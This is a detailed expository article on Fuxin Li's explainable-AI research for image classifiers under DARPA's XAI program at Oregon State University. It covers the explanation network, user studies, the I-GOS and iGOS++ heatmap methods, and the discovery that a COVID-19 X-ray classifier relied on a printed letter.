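# Fuxin Li's Work in Oregon State University's DARPA Explainable AI Program

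## The DARPA program, the Oregon State team and Li's part in it

Fuxin Li is a computer scientist at Oregon State University who studies how to explain the decisions of image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "school bus". Most of the classifiers Li worked on are convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect small visual patterns in an image and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones. From 2017 to about 2021, this research was part of the Explainable AI program, or XAI, of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. The program aimed to help people who depend on AI systems understand them and trust them to the right degree. Li was one of eight professors on the Oregon State team. The team's official assignment was to explain agents that make sequences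 of decisions on their own, tested in strategy games, which is a fairly different problem from explaining image classifiers.

### Why DARPA wanted explanations

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, treats the lack of explanations in AI as partly a result of the field's success. In its account, early AI programs worked by logical steps over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a trace of the steps served as a kind of explanation of how a program had reached its answer. But these programs were too expensive to build and broke down in messy real-world conditions. The methods that replaced them learn from examples and store the result in an internal form, which in a deep neural network can be millions of numbers that nobody can simply read off.

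David Gunning, the program's manager, illustrated the point with a photograph of a cat. In the version in Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), a network receives the photograph and returns "This is a cat (p = 0.93)". The number is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the category. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it knows, so 0.93 for "cat" leaves 0.07 for all the others. This confidence need not match how often the network is right. It also doesn't help answer the questions that Gunning (2016) imagined a user asking in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders: "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" Gunning envisioned a future system that would support the answer "cat" with reasons (fur, whiskers, claws) and a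 picture of the feature that mattered.

The Department of Defense had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious items in large amounts of data. Many are false alarms, and the analyst has to choose which to pursue. The other was a test pilot or operator who has to decide when to use an autonomous system, perhaps on missions its designers never planned for. Knowing that a system is right 90% of the time doesn't help either of them much, because they have to decide about one item or one mission.

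### What the program asked for

DARPA's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says researchers were to produce more explainable models while keeping "a high level of learning performance", which mostly means accuracy, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA assumed that the first aim would be hard because the most accurate methods, including deep networks, seemed to be the least explainable, while easily read methods such as decision trees were less accurate. This trade-off was more a working assumption than a finding, and Gunning and Aha describe their own graph of it as "notional".

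The call suggested several approaches to explainable AI. In "deep explanation", researchers would modify or add to deep networks so that they produce more explainable features. Researchers could also build models with a readable structure from the start ("interpretable models"), or treat an existing model as a black box and experiment on it to infer a simpler approximation ("model induction"). DARPA's slides listed Oregon State under deep explanation, but the label fits Li's work only loosely because his methods explain a classifier after it has been trained, without changing it.

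Eleven teams won awards to develop systems. Each had to supply an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part the user sees and interacts with. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to measure whether an explanation was effective. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

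Work began in May 2017. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, the teams demonstrated their systems on test problems of their own choosing. The second phase, which lasted 30 months, was for formal evaluations. Under the 2016 call, the evaluator was to define common problems for these evaluations, but in 2019 Gunning and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator chose together. All the problems fell into two areas. "Data analytics" meant classifying events of interest in images, video and other data. "Autonomy" meant reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Three teams worked in both areas and five worked only in data analytics. The other three, Carnegie Mellon University, the Palo Alto Research Center and Oregon State, worked only in autonomy.

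DARPA did not think that a computer could score an explanation by itself. The test was whether the explanation helped a person, and that called for experiments with people, some of whom would see explanations while others would not. Among the things to measure were two that matter throughout Li's work:

- A **mental model** is a user's working idea of how a system behaves. Gunning and Aha tie it to a practical test, the ability to predict what the system will do in new situations.
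- **Appropriate trust** is the ability to know when to rely on a system and when to doubt it.

An explanation can serve DARPA's aim of appropriate trust even if it lowers a user's overall trust. Suppose a classifier is right nine times in ten and a user accepts every answer. The user will be wrong whenever the classifier is. An explanation that exposed the wrong answers would help, but one that only made the user more comfortable would not. According to the psychology team, an explanation revises the user's mental model, and a better mental model leads to better performance and better-placed trust.

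### The award and the team

Oregon State University announced in 2017 that eight of its computer science professors had received $6.5 million from DARPA over four years, with Alan Fern as principal investigator. A trade-press reprint, *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017), is dated June 28 and gives the same sum. The award averages about $1.6 million a year, within the $800,000 to $2 million range that Gunning had told bidders to expect. The university called it a grant, although DARPA's call had ruled out grants in favor of contracts, cooperative agreements and similar instruments.

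Oregon State University's later article *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, from December 2021, gives a larger figure of $7.1 million, again for four years and a team of eight. It also reports that DARPA extended the funding by one year, but it attaches the full $7.1 million to the four-year award and does not explain the extra $600,000.

The project was called "Explanation-Informed Acceptance Testing of Deep Adaptive Programs", or xACT, which is why "adaptive programs" and "acceptance testing" appear beside Oregon State's name in DARPA's charts. In an adaptive program, the programmer writes most of the code by hand but leaves certain decisions open. At each of these choice points, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning makes the decision. In acceptance testing, a customer checks a product before taking delivery. In xACT, test pilots would study an agent's explanations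 and judge whether its reasons were good enough for them to accept it.

One component of this plan came from Li's research. Gunning and Aha report that, for each decision-making network, the team would train a second "explanation network", using a method by Zhongang Qi and Li, to reduce the decision to a few features. Human experts would then name those features, and visualization tools would show what each one responded to. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* has a diagram of the system that includes the explanation network, a "saliency visualizer" and a naming interface. The explanation network is not limited to games, however, and Li's group developed it on photographs.

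The clearest record of who was supposed to do what is a single slide. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update from November of that year, lists Fern as principal investigator and divides the other seven professors into two groups:

| Part of the project | Members |
|---|---|
| Explainable model | Tom Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Prasad Tadepalli, Weng-Keen Wong |
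| Explanation interface | Margaret Burnett, Martin Erwig, Liang Huang |

Minsuk Kahng, who became a co-author in both strands of the team's research, is not on the 2017 list.

The public record shows little about Dietterich's part in the program. The slide puts him in the explainable-model group, but his name does not appear on the papers about the explanation network or the graphs that Li's group built later, or on the main papers about the game studies. He may well have contributed in ways that author lists do not record, such as by giving advice or working on the original proposal.

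### Flaws in a game-playing agent

Fern and Burnett led the strand closest to the official assignment, in which people looked for flaws in agents playing Tug of War, a simplified game based on StarCraft II. Two AI players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases, while an interface displays the actions that one of them considered and the outcomes it predicted. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* that participants had to invent a way of inspecting the agent as well as understand it. The team therefore gave them a process adapted from the after-action review, a debriefing routine that the US Army devised in the 1970s. At each decision the reviewer predicts what the agent will do, records what it did, explains why and suggests changes. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the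 routine on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations, which contained ten bugs, such as a forecast of two new units from a building that can produce only one. The 33 participants with the review filed an average of 13.2 problem reports and found about 23% of the bugs, while the 32 without it filed 6.3 and found about 8%. Khanna and colleagues also write that the review made people about six times as likely to find a given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of bugs found rose by a factor of about three.

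According to Fern in the university's 2021 article, these results impressed DARPA and led to the extra year of funding. The same article covers Li's discovery that a network for diagnosing COVID-19 relied partly on a letter printed on the X-rays. His image work was a separate part of a larger project, so neither the StarCraft results nor the extension should count as evidence for his methods.

### Li's strand: explaining image classifiers

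*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), with Li as corresponding author, is a separate summary of the image work. Li is the only author common to all these projects. He co-wrote the work on the explanation network with Qi and Saeed Khorram, was an author of the heatmap methods that followed, and developed structured attention graphs with Vivswan Shitole, Kahng, Tadepalli and Fern. These graphs show several explanations of one image. It is fair to say that Li led the image work, though no official chart lists him as head of a separate strand.

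Li's group made the unusual choice at the outset to explain networks without human language. When the award was announced, Fern had spoken of translating a network's decisions into "sentences and visualizations", and DARPA's cat example came with a list of words. The group gave two reasons. First, people and networks may not reach conclusions in the same way, so a fluent verbal account could describe human reasoning and mislead users about the machine's. Second, a network might detect something for which people have no concept yet, as had already happened in Go and chess. Leaving out words makes the user's job harder, since a highlighted patch of a bird's head comes with no caption, but it removes one easy way of producing explanations that sound right and are false.

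A heatmap, also called a saliency map, marks the regions of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision, usually with warm colors laid over the original. A heatmap would have nothing to highlight if the decision depended evenly on the whole image, so the method relies on what the group calls the locality assumption, that a classifier can reach its decision from part of the image.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is a widely used way to make a heatmap, and Li's group compared its own methods with it. It works at a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells. Many "feature maps" at that layer record how strongly different patterns are present in each cell. Grad-CAM computes gradients, which measure how much the score for "cat" would change if the values in each feature map rose slightly. It averages the gradients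 over each map to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the photograph. This takes a fraction of a second, but the heatmap has low resolution. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which can hide a small detail.

Burnett's side of the project had some reason to doubt that such a picture improves anyone's mental model. In an experiment that Dodge and colleagues summarize, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple game and tried to predict each one. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than the group that saw neither, and predictions were erratic in every group. The result does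 not carry over directly from a game agent to an image classifier, but it gives no grounds for assuming that a heatmap is enough to improve someone's mental model.

A heatmap of this kind also explains only one image at a time. A user who wants to know how a classifier tells one species of bird from another would have to look through many heatmaps and guess at the pattern. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a global explanation as one that covers a classifier's decisions on many images at once, and so might give users a more complete mental model. Li's group worked on global explanations first, with the explanation network.

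## Extracting visual concepts from a classifier

Li's group had ruled out human language as a source of concepts, which left only the classifier. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) wanted explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D", as when a person calls an animal a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Captioning systems could already produce such explanations, but they learn from human-written sentences, so they can't help in a field that has no human experts. The group's explanation network, or XNN, searches the classifier for B, C and D and shows each as a set of heatmaps. Users have to work out what the heatmaps in each set have in common.

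Pazzani et al. (2022) disagree with this approach in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, arguing that heatmaps offer little to users unfamiliar with deep learning and that explanations should resemble what experts tell one another, their apprentices and novices. That is reasonable where experts exist and the network classifies images in roughly the way they do. Li's group designed XNN for cases where one of those conditions fails, but tested it mostly on images of birds and rooms, which people can describe well.

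### How the explanation network works

The main test case was a CNN that sorts photographs into 200 bird species. Late in this network, one layer describes the whole image with 4,096 numbers. From these the network computes a score for each species, usually between 0 and 50, and then converts the scores into confidences. XNN explains one species' score at a time, so each species needs its own XNN. For a given photograph:

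1. XNN takes the 4,096 numbers from the classifier.
2. A small neural network compresses them in stages, to 800 numbers, then 100, then five. These last five are the x-features, the few concepts that XNN extracts.
3. A linear formula predicts the classifier's score: v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + v₃E₃ + v₄E₄ + v₅E₅. Each E is the value of an x-feature in this photograph, and each v is a weight that XNN has learned for the species.
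4. A heatmap tool called ExcitationBP traces each x-feature back to the pixels behind it.

Each product in the formula is one x-feature's contribution to the score. For a European goldfinch, an x-feature that Qi and colleagues interpreted as "golden feather" contributed 63.1, and one they interpreted as "red forehead" contributed 15.2. The formula is easy to read only because the complicated part happens earlier, in the compression.

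Qi and colleagues tried a simpler method on 30 species, picking out a few of the 4,096 numbers and ignoring the rest. The predicted score was off by an average of 3.7 with about eight numbers, and still by 1.0 with 232. With XNN's five x-features, the error was less than 0.2 across all 200 species. The information behind a decision is apparently spread over many units, so XNN has to combine them.

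### The three parts of the loss

XNN learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far it is from what its designers want. Leaving aside a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

faithfulness + β × sparse reconstruction + η × orthogonality,

where the researchers choose β and η to set how much the last two terms count.

The faithfulness term is the squared difference between XNN's predicted score and the classifier's actual score, averaged over the training images. Without it, the x-features could describe the photographs well but be largely unrelated to the classifier's decision. Qi and colleagues checked this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. When they replaced the classifier's scores with those predicted by the autoencoder, only 69% of test images kept the same label, compared with 99.99% for XNN.

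A network can satisfy faithfulness alone by making one x-feature equal to the score. The prediction would be perfect, but the explanation would amount to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". A plain network trained only for faithfulness tended toward this solution. In one example with three x-features, two were nearly identical and only one counted in favor of the species.

The reconstruction term blocks this shortcut by making XNN rebuild the original 4,096 numbers from the five x-features, which a single score cannot do well. But rebuilding all of them would fill the x-features with information irrelevant to the species. The term is therefore the average, over the 4,096 numbers, of log(1 + q × Q), where Q is the mean squared error in rebuilding a number and q is a constant. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slowly for large errors. If q is 1, an error of 10 gives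 a penalty of 2.4 and an error of 100 gives only 4.6. The reconstruction is called "sparse" because XNN can rebuild many of the numbers poorly and concentrate on those that also help to predict the score.

The orthogonality term treats each x-feature's values over all the training images as a vector and computes the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors. This is 1 when the two vectors are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. Without this term, several x-features could represent the same cue, and the user could see the same reason five times.

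The group also wanted each x-feature to cover only a small part of the bird, so that people could recognize it. The bird photographs come with labels for 15 body parts. By the group's measure, a heatmap of the whole prediction spread over about 13 of them, and the heatmap of an average x-feature spread over about seven. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reviewers thought seven was too many. The group replied that six of the 15 parts are on the head, where a slightly blurred heatmap covers several at once. The 2017 results suggest another explanation, that the 4,096 original numbers are just as spread out on average, so XNN may have been near the limit of what that layer allows.

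In another test, the researchers hid everything outside the highlighted regions, filled the gaps with an inpainting program and gave the result back to the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on 30 species fell from 88% on the full photographs to 84% with the regions from the x-features, and to 67% with those from a single heatmap of the whole prediction. Some of the x-features' advantage may come from area, since five heatmaps can leave more of the bird visible than one.

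XNN was less exact on a second classifier, which recognizes scenes. For ten kinds of room, about 95% of test images kept their label. One x-feature for "bedroom" always picked out the bed, while another seemed to respond to rectangles in general. Few people would give rectangles as a reason for calling a room a bedroom, so the second feature is a small example of what the group hoped to find by leaving out human vocabulary.

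### Two user studies

None of these measurements involved people, but DARPA wanted to know whether explanations help them. In one study, non-experts tried to tell apart five types of gull that look very similar. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that their accuracy was 56% without XNN's visualizations and 72% with them. The paper calls this gain of 16 percentage points a 28% improvement, which is relative to the 56% baseline. It describes the gain as significant but doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error, so it is hard to say how precise the figure is.

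The other study used four categories of breast cancer cells. The group expected these to be hard for people who knew no molecular biology, but after a short learning period the participants did almost as well as the network. The explanations did not improve their performance. People learn new visual categories quickly. The group concluded that explanations can raise people's accuracy only on tasks that are hard enough, and that such tasks are difficult to find.

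The gull result is good evidence that people can learn something from a network, a hope that was one of the group's two reasons for avoiding language. It also counts somewhat against Pazzani et al., since people with no expertise in gulls benefited from pictures without captions. It can't show whether an expert's description would have helped them more, because the study compared having XNN visualizations with having none.

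The study is a weak test of participants' mental models of the classifier, though. A participant who names a gull correctly may agree with an accurate classifier without knowing anything about how it works, because both are usually right. The group acknowledges this and suggests asking users to predict the answers of several networks of differing accuracy. Someone who simply worked out the right answer would then do badly at predicting what an inaccurate network would say.

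### Two cues in one x-feature

One problem with the x-features themselves was that the same x-feature could mark different things in different photographs, as it did for downy woodpeckers. Only males of this species have a red spot on the head. The first x-feature fell on that spot in photographs of males, but on stripes on the head and body in photographs of females. The second x-feature picked out the stripes on the body in both sexes. A user who had seen only males would reasonably conclude that the first x-feature meant "red spot", which is wrong for females.

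The loss allows a single x-feature to mix different visual cues. Suppose that three of six photographs of a species show cue A, the other three show cue B, and either cue is enough to identify the bird. One x-feature that is high whenever A or B is present predicts the score correctly for all six, which satisfies the faithfulness term. The orthogonality term only compares x-features with one another, so it doesn't penalize a mixture within one. Reconstruction might favor keeping A and B apart, but the logarithm lets XNN leave the numbers that distinguish them unreconstructed. The training labels don't help separate the cues either, because they give the species but not the sex.

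In 2017, Qi and colleagues described the woodpeckers in an appendix as "an interesting failure case". By 2021, the group called merged features "quite ubiquitous" in its experiments and a fundamental difficulty. Packing several cues into one internal feature is efficient for a classifier. Preventing this would require a loss that rewards x-features for each representing one concept people recognize, and the group knew of no reliable way to compute that automatically.

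### Asking people to sort and name the features

A computer could not judge whether an x-feature represented a single concept, so the group asked people. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave five annotators about 1,500 heatmaps from 691 photographs of 12 bird species. For each photograph they used only the "significant" x-features, the smallest set that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score, which usually meant two or three heatmaps. The annotators saw the heatmaps for one species together, without being told which x-feature each came from. They sorted the heatmaps into groups that made sense to them, named the groups and left out any heatmaps they could not interpret.

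The annotators left out roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps for most species. Some of these highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, which could indicate a problem with the classifier. Most annotators named every significant x-feature in fewer than half of the photographs, although they named at least one in the great majority.

The study also gives a rough measure of how mixed the x-features were. For each x-feature, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found the concept an annotator had assigned most often and calculated the share of the named heatmaps that fitted it. The average was between 48% and 58%, depending on the annotator, and ranged by species from 37% for the common tern to 77% for the red-winged blackbird. Not all of this mixing is the kind of merging seen in the woodpecker example, because an annotator who separates "eye" from "head" will split a fairly consistent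 x-feature. Still, a user who assumed each x-feature meant one thing would often have been wrong.

Annotators agreed with one another more closely than the x-features matched the annotators' concepts. Most heatmaps were named either by all five people or by none. When the researchers matched two annotators' groups one to one, the matches covered 78% of the heatmaps both had named. Coverage rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's. The names were much less consistent, which somewhat supports the group's caution about language. One annotator's "Eye" could match another's "Head and Wing", and the researchers warn against relying on exact names.

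The names do make it possible to summarize many decisions. With one annotator's names, the explanation was "eye" alone in 88% of the photographs of the black-capped vireo, a species the classifier identified with 96% accuracy. Someone who doubted that the eye is enough to identify a vireo would have a reason to test the classifier further, a reason they would not get from the accuracy figure. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) developed these summaries further in *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition*, a study with two recognition tasks. Participants again arrived at a small number of concepts, with significant agreement among them.

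### Trust, and a doubt about the heatmaps

The group came to regard asking users whether they trusted the network more as a poor measure of its explanations. In many of its studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust while their ability to predict the network's output stayed the same or fell, which is the opposite of DARPA's appropriate trust. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* cites other research in which people liked attractive visualizations whether or not they were faithful to the network, and recommends measuring what users can do over asking how they feel.

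It also recommends that researchers publish user studies that fail. Participants have limited attention, so a study can cover only a few categories, and readers may suspect that the researchers picked the ones where their method worked. In medicine, small drug trials lead to larger ones, and researchers publish the larger ones even when the drug fails. Computer science has few equivalents, because its publishing culture favors new methods over large tests of old ones. A result like the cancer-cell study's might otherwise have gone unreported. The gull study covered only five types of bird and needs a larger follow-up.

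The group later judged ExcitationBP, the tool that drew all the heatmaps XNN had shown to users, to be "not always reliable". It scored well on a standard test of whether a heatmap highlights the main object in a picture. But other researchers had found that heatmaps of this type tend to follow conspicuous features, such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. Objects usually have strong edges, so a heatmap can pass the test without revealing much about the network.

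The doubt doesn't affect XNN's faithfulness scores, which involve no heatmaps. It does affect the measurements of how many body parts an x-feature covers, the vireo summary and the interpretation of the woodpeckers. The gull participants' 16-point gain in telling gulls apart still stands, but it no longer shows that they learned the network's own cues. A heatmap that followed the edge of a bill or a wing could have taught people where to look even if the classifier was using something else. The masking test offers some reassurance, since the classifier could still identify most birds from the highlighted regions, but it shows only that those regions were sufficient, not that the classifier normally relied on them. The group decided that it could not build credible global explanations without reliable explanations of single images, and turned to making better heatmaps.

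## Heatmaps found by optimization, and the COVID-19 X-ray case

The pointing game, the test that ExcitationBP had passed, checks whether a heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object. This works only if the classifier relies on the object itself. If a classifier recognizes yachts by the water around them, an accurate heatmap will mark the water and fail the test. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, instead judged heatmaps by changing the image and measuring how the classifier's confidence changed. They also introduced a heatmap method called I-GOS, which Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021) extended in *iGOS++*. DARPA's contract with Oregon State helped pay for both papers.

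### Deletion and insertion scores

Both papers use two scores that Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018. To compute the deletion score, a program replaces the photograph's pixels with heavily blurred versions, a few at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, where higher is better, the program starts with the blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

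Suppose a photograph of a cat has only four patches, and a heatmap ranks them face, body, tail, background. The confidences below are invented:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is the average height of the four segments. For deletion, this is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) / 4, or about 0.21. A heatmap with the opposite ranking, background first and face last, would do badly on both metrics, scoring 0.69 on deletion and 0.21 on insertion.

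The group recommends reading the two scores together because a good result on either one alone is easy to get. A few damaging changes can ruin the classifier's confidence without showing what the classifier relied on, which gives a good deletion score and a poor insertion score. A vague heatmap that covers the object and much of its surroundings can do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

### Searching for a mask

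If these scores describe a good heatmap, a program could search for one directly. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi had done this for deletion in 2017. Their method looks for a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps a pixel as it is and 0 replaces it with its blurred version. It tries to minimize

confidence in the masked image + λ₁ × amount removed + λ₂ × roughness,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Confidence alone would favor blurring the whole picture, so the second term charges for everything the mask removes. Roughness measures how much neighboring mask values differ, and penalizing it discourages a scatter of dots. The finished heatmap highlights the places where the mask is close to 0.

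The usual method is gradient descent. The program computes how a tiny change in each mask value would affect the total, adjusts the mask slightly to lower the total, and repeats. It stops at any mask that no tiny change can improve, even if a very different mask would be much better. In a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, the final mask highlighted a person, and in a photograph of an impala it highlighted grass. The search was also slow, taking up to 500 steps and about 17 seconds per image.

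I-GOS uses the fact that a mask of all zeros, which blurs the whole image, brings the confidence close to zero. This mask removes far too much to be an explanation, but it gives the search a direction. At each step, I-GOS averages the gradients at about 20 points along a straight path from the current masked image to the fully blurred one. This average is called an integrated gradient. Suppose fading a cat's face by a tenth leaves the confidence at 0.99, while fading it by half lowers the confidence to 0.2. The gradient for the face would be very small at the original photograph, but the average would include the steep drop further along the path.

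The terms for size and roughness still use ordinary gradients, which keep the mask from spreading over the whole image. I-GOS also adds random noise to the image at each point on the path so the mask doesn't depend on fragile details. At each step, it tries a large change first, then shrinks the change until the total falls enough.

The best evidence that I-GOS gets stuck less badly is that it reached a lower total than the other search in all three settings Qi and colleagues tried, for example 0.61 against 0.68. Both searches used the same λ₁ and λ₂. Qi and colleagues could not prove that I-GOS always converges, and they sometimes saw it stop at a poor mask. I-GOS took about six seconds per image, and improved code later cut this to 1.5 seconds.

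On 5,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, I-GOS had better deletion and insertion scores than every method the group compared it with. ExcitationBP had the worst deletion scores, which fits the group's doubts about the heatmaps in its earlier user studies. I-GOS was only slightly better than Grad-CAM at Grad-CAM's own resolution. With 7-by-7 heatmaps on ResNet50, a widely used CNN, I-GOS scored 0.161 on deletion against Grad-CAM's 0.168, and 0.663 on insertion against 0.652. The main practical advantage of I-GOS over Grad-CAM was that it could also produce heatmaps as detailed as 224 by 224.

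### When a mask only breaks the object

Higher resolution worsened one weakness of the masks, which can hide an object from the classifier without marking enough of it to be recognized. A tiger beetle has long, thin legs, and if a high-resolution mask cuts each leg at a few points, the classifier no longer recognizes the beetle and the deletion score is excellent. But neither the classifier nor a person can recognize a beetle from those points alone. When the resolution of I-GOS masks increased from 7 by 7 to 224 by 224 on ResNet50, the average deletion score improved from 0.161 to 0.042, while the average insertion score fell from 0.663 to 0.585.

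iGOS++ therefore adds a second goal, that the classifier should recognize the object from the highlighted region alone. The obvious way is to add an insertion term to the objective and keep a single mask. At 28 by 28 this went badly, with a deletion score of 0.204 and an insertion score of 0.510, both worse than I-GOS had managed without it. (At 224 by 224 the single mask did beat I-GOS on both scores, so the paper's general dismissal of this simpler version goes a bit too far.)

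Khorram and colleagues had more success with two masks, X for deletion and Y for insertion. Their program minimizes

D(X) − I(Y) + D(XY) − I(XY) + size + roughness.

D is the confidence after the program removes what a mask marks, and I is the confidence when only the marked region is visible. XY is the product of the two masks, multiplied value by value. Since 0 means "marked", the product is low wherever either mask is low, so the final heatmap covers roughly everything that X or Y marks. The size and roughness penalties apply to this combined mask, which must also pass both tests.

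iGOS++ also changed the roughness term, making the penalty for a difference between neighboring mask values depend on how similar the image is at those two places. It multiplies the squared difference in the mask by e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference in pixel value and σ is a constant. If two neighboring pixels have the same color, d is 0 and the full penalty applies. Across a sharp edge, the penalty almost disappears. The mask can therefore end at the edge of a beetle's leg with little penalty, but is penalized more for stopping halfway along it. Without this term, deletion at 224 by 224 was better (0.025 against 0.033), but insertion fell from 0.726 to 0.674. One would expect this if the term mainly prevents masks that break up objects.

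With the full method, 6% of the pixels in the beetle photograph were enough for 99.2% confidence. The averages for ResNet50 were:

| Heatmap resolution | Deletion, I-GOS | Deletion, iGOS++ | Insertion, I-GOS | Insertion, iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.663 | 0.733 |

Khorram and colleagues write that iGOS++ is superior at all resolutions, which is true for insertion but not for deletion. At 7 by 7, its deletion score is worse than that of I-GOS and worse than Grad-CAM's 0.168. On a second network, VGG19, its deletion score at 224 by 224 was also very slightly worse than that of I-GOS. iGOS++ is also slower, taking 12 to 17 seconds per image. It is most useful for detailed heatmaps, which the group soon needed for COVID-19 X-rays.

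### The letter on the X-rays

In 2020 there was great interest in diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which are much cheaper than CT scans. Khorram and colleagues trained an existing network design, COVID-Net, on COVIDx, a public dataset with 13,786 training images and 1,572 validation images. The network sorts X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. When the group applied iGOS++ to it, some of the heatmaps highlighted a letter "R" printed on the film, the kind that usually marks the patient's right side. The iGOS++ heatmaps were 32 by 32, while Grad-CAM's 8-by-8 heatmap was too coarse to pick out the letter.

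The group then tested whether the letter affected the diagnosis. They blurred a copy of one image and restored the top 6% of pixels, including the "R". The classifier chose COVID-19 with 43% confidence, which can be the highest among three classes. In another test, they removed a small share of the highlighted pixels, 12% in one example, from X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and the classifier no longer chose COVID-19.

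A third test did not depend on the heatmaps. The group took a few X-rays from patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia and blurred them until the classifier classified them all as normal. They then used a text detector to find the printed characters and sharpened only those. The classifier changed every diagnosis to COVID-19, including those of the pneumonia patients. This is good evidence that the text could influence the classifier. However, sharp text on a blurred chest X-ray is an unusual image, and the group describes cases where text decided an ordinary diagnosis as occasional, without giving a count.

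To fix the problem, they erased the text from all the training and validation images, filled the gaps with an inpainting program and trained the classifier again:

| Measure | Original images | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.19 | 95.93 |
| Precision | 95.75 | 95.70 |
| Recall | 91.85 | 94.49 |
| F1 | 93.81 | 95.08 |

For COVID-19, recall is the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, precision is the share of its COVID-19 diagnoses that are correct, and F1 combines the two. Recall improved but precision was flat, although the abstract says that both improved significantly. The gain in recall is useful because a patient whose case is missed may go untreated or infect others.

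The group validated both versions of the classifier on COVIDx images, cleaned in the second case, and used no data from an outside hospital. The gain therefore can't show that the corrected classifier would work better at a new hospital, which is the main concern with a network that reads labels. Any other quirk shared by the training and validation images would still raise its score. The reported scores are also the best that each version reached on the validation set, so they are probably a little optimistic.

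The rise in scores is somewhat surprising. If the letter had been a reliable shortcut throughout COVIDx, removing it should have hurt performance on validation images from the same collection. The rise suggests that the classifier had relied on a coincidence in the training images, although some of the difference could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

### Grading a method on its own objective

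One objection to the score tables is that iGOS++ is graded on what it optimizes. It searches for masks with low confidence after deletion and high confidence after insertion, the two measures in the tables, whereas Grad-CAM optimizes neither. Some of the group's own results support this objection. When they replaced the deletion goal in I-GOS with an insertion goal, the insertion score at 28 by 28 rose from 0.599 to 0.723, almost as high as that of iGOS++, while the deletion score got worse. Much of the improvement in insertion apparently comes from optimizing for it directly.

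The group's main defense is that the scores come from interventions on the image. A heatmap can't score well just by looking plausible, because changing the highlighted pixels has to change the classifier's output. This is a strong defense if the goal is to find a small region that is necessary and sufficient for the classifier's prediction. It doesn't show that this is the only such region, or that people learn anything from seeing it.

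Khorram and colleagues also ran two randomization checks, which test whether a method explains the classifier or just traces the image. In the first, scrambling even one layer of the classifier pushed its confidence close to zero, and iGOS++ returned the nearly blank heatmap it starts with. It passed almost automatically, because the search had almost no confidence left to reduce. In the second, they trained one small network on pictures of clothing with the correct labels and another with random labels. The heatmaps for the two networks were clearly different, so iGOS++ was not just drawing outlines. They showed this with example pictures but did not measure how much the heatmaps differed.

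The results on adversarial images are more informative. These are photographs with small changes designed to fool a classifier, in this case to make VGG19 call them Persian cats. iGOS++ searched for a small region that would produce that label but did not find one. VGG19's confidence in the label stayed low until almost every pixel was restored. A method can therefore optimize insertion and still get a poor insertion score when no compact region supports the label. The group showed only four such images.

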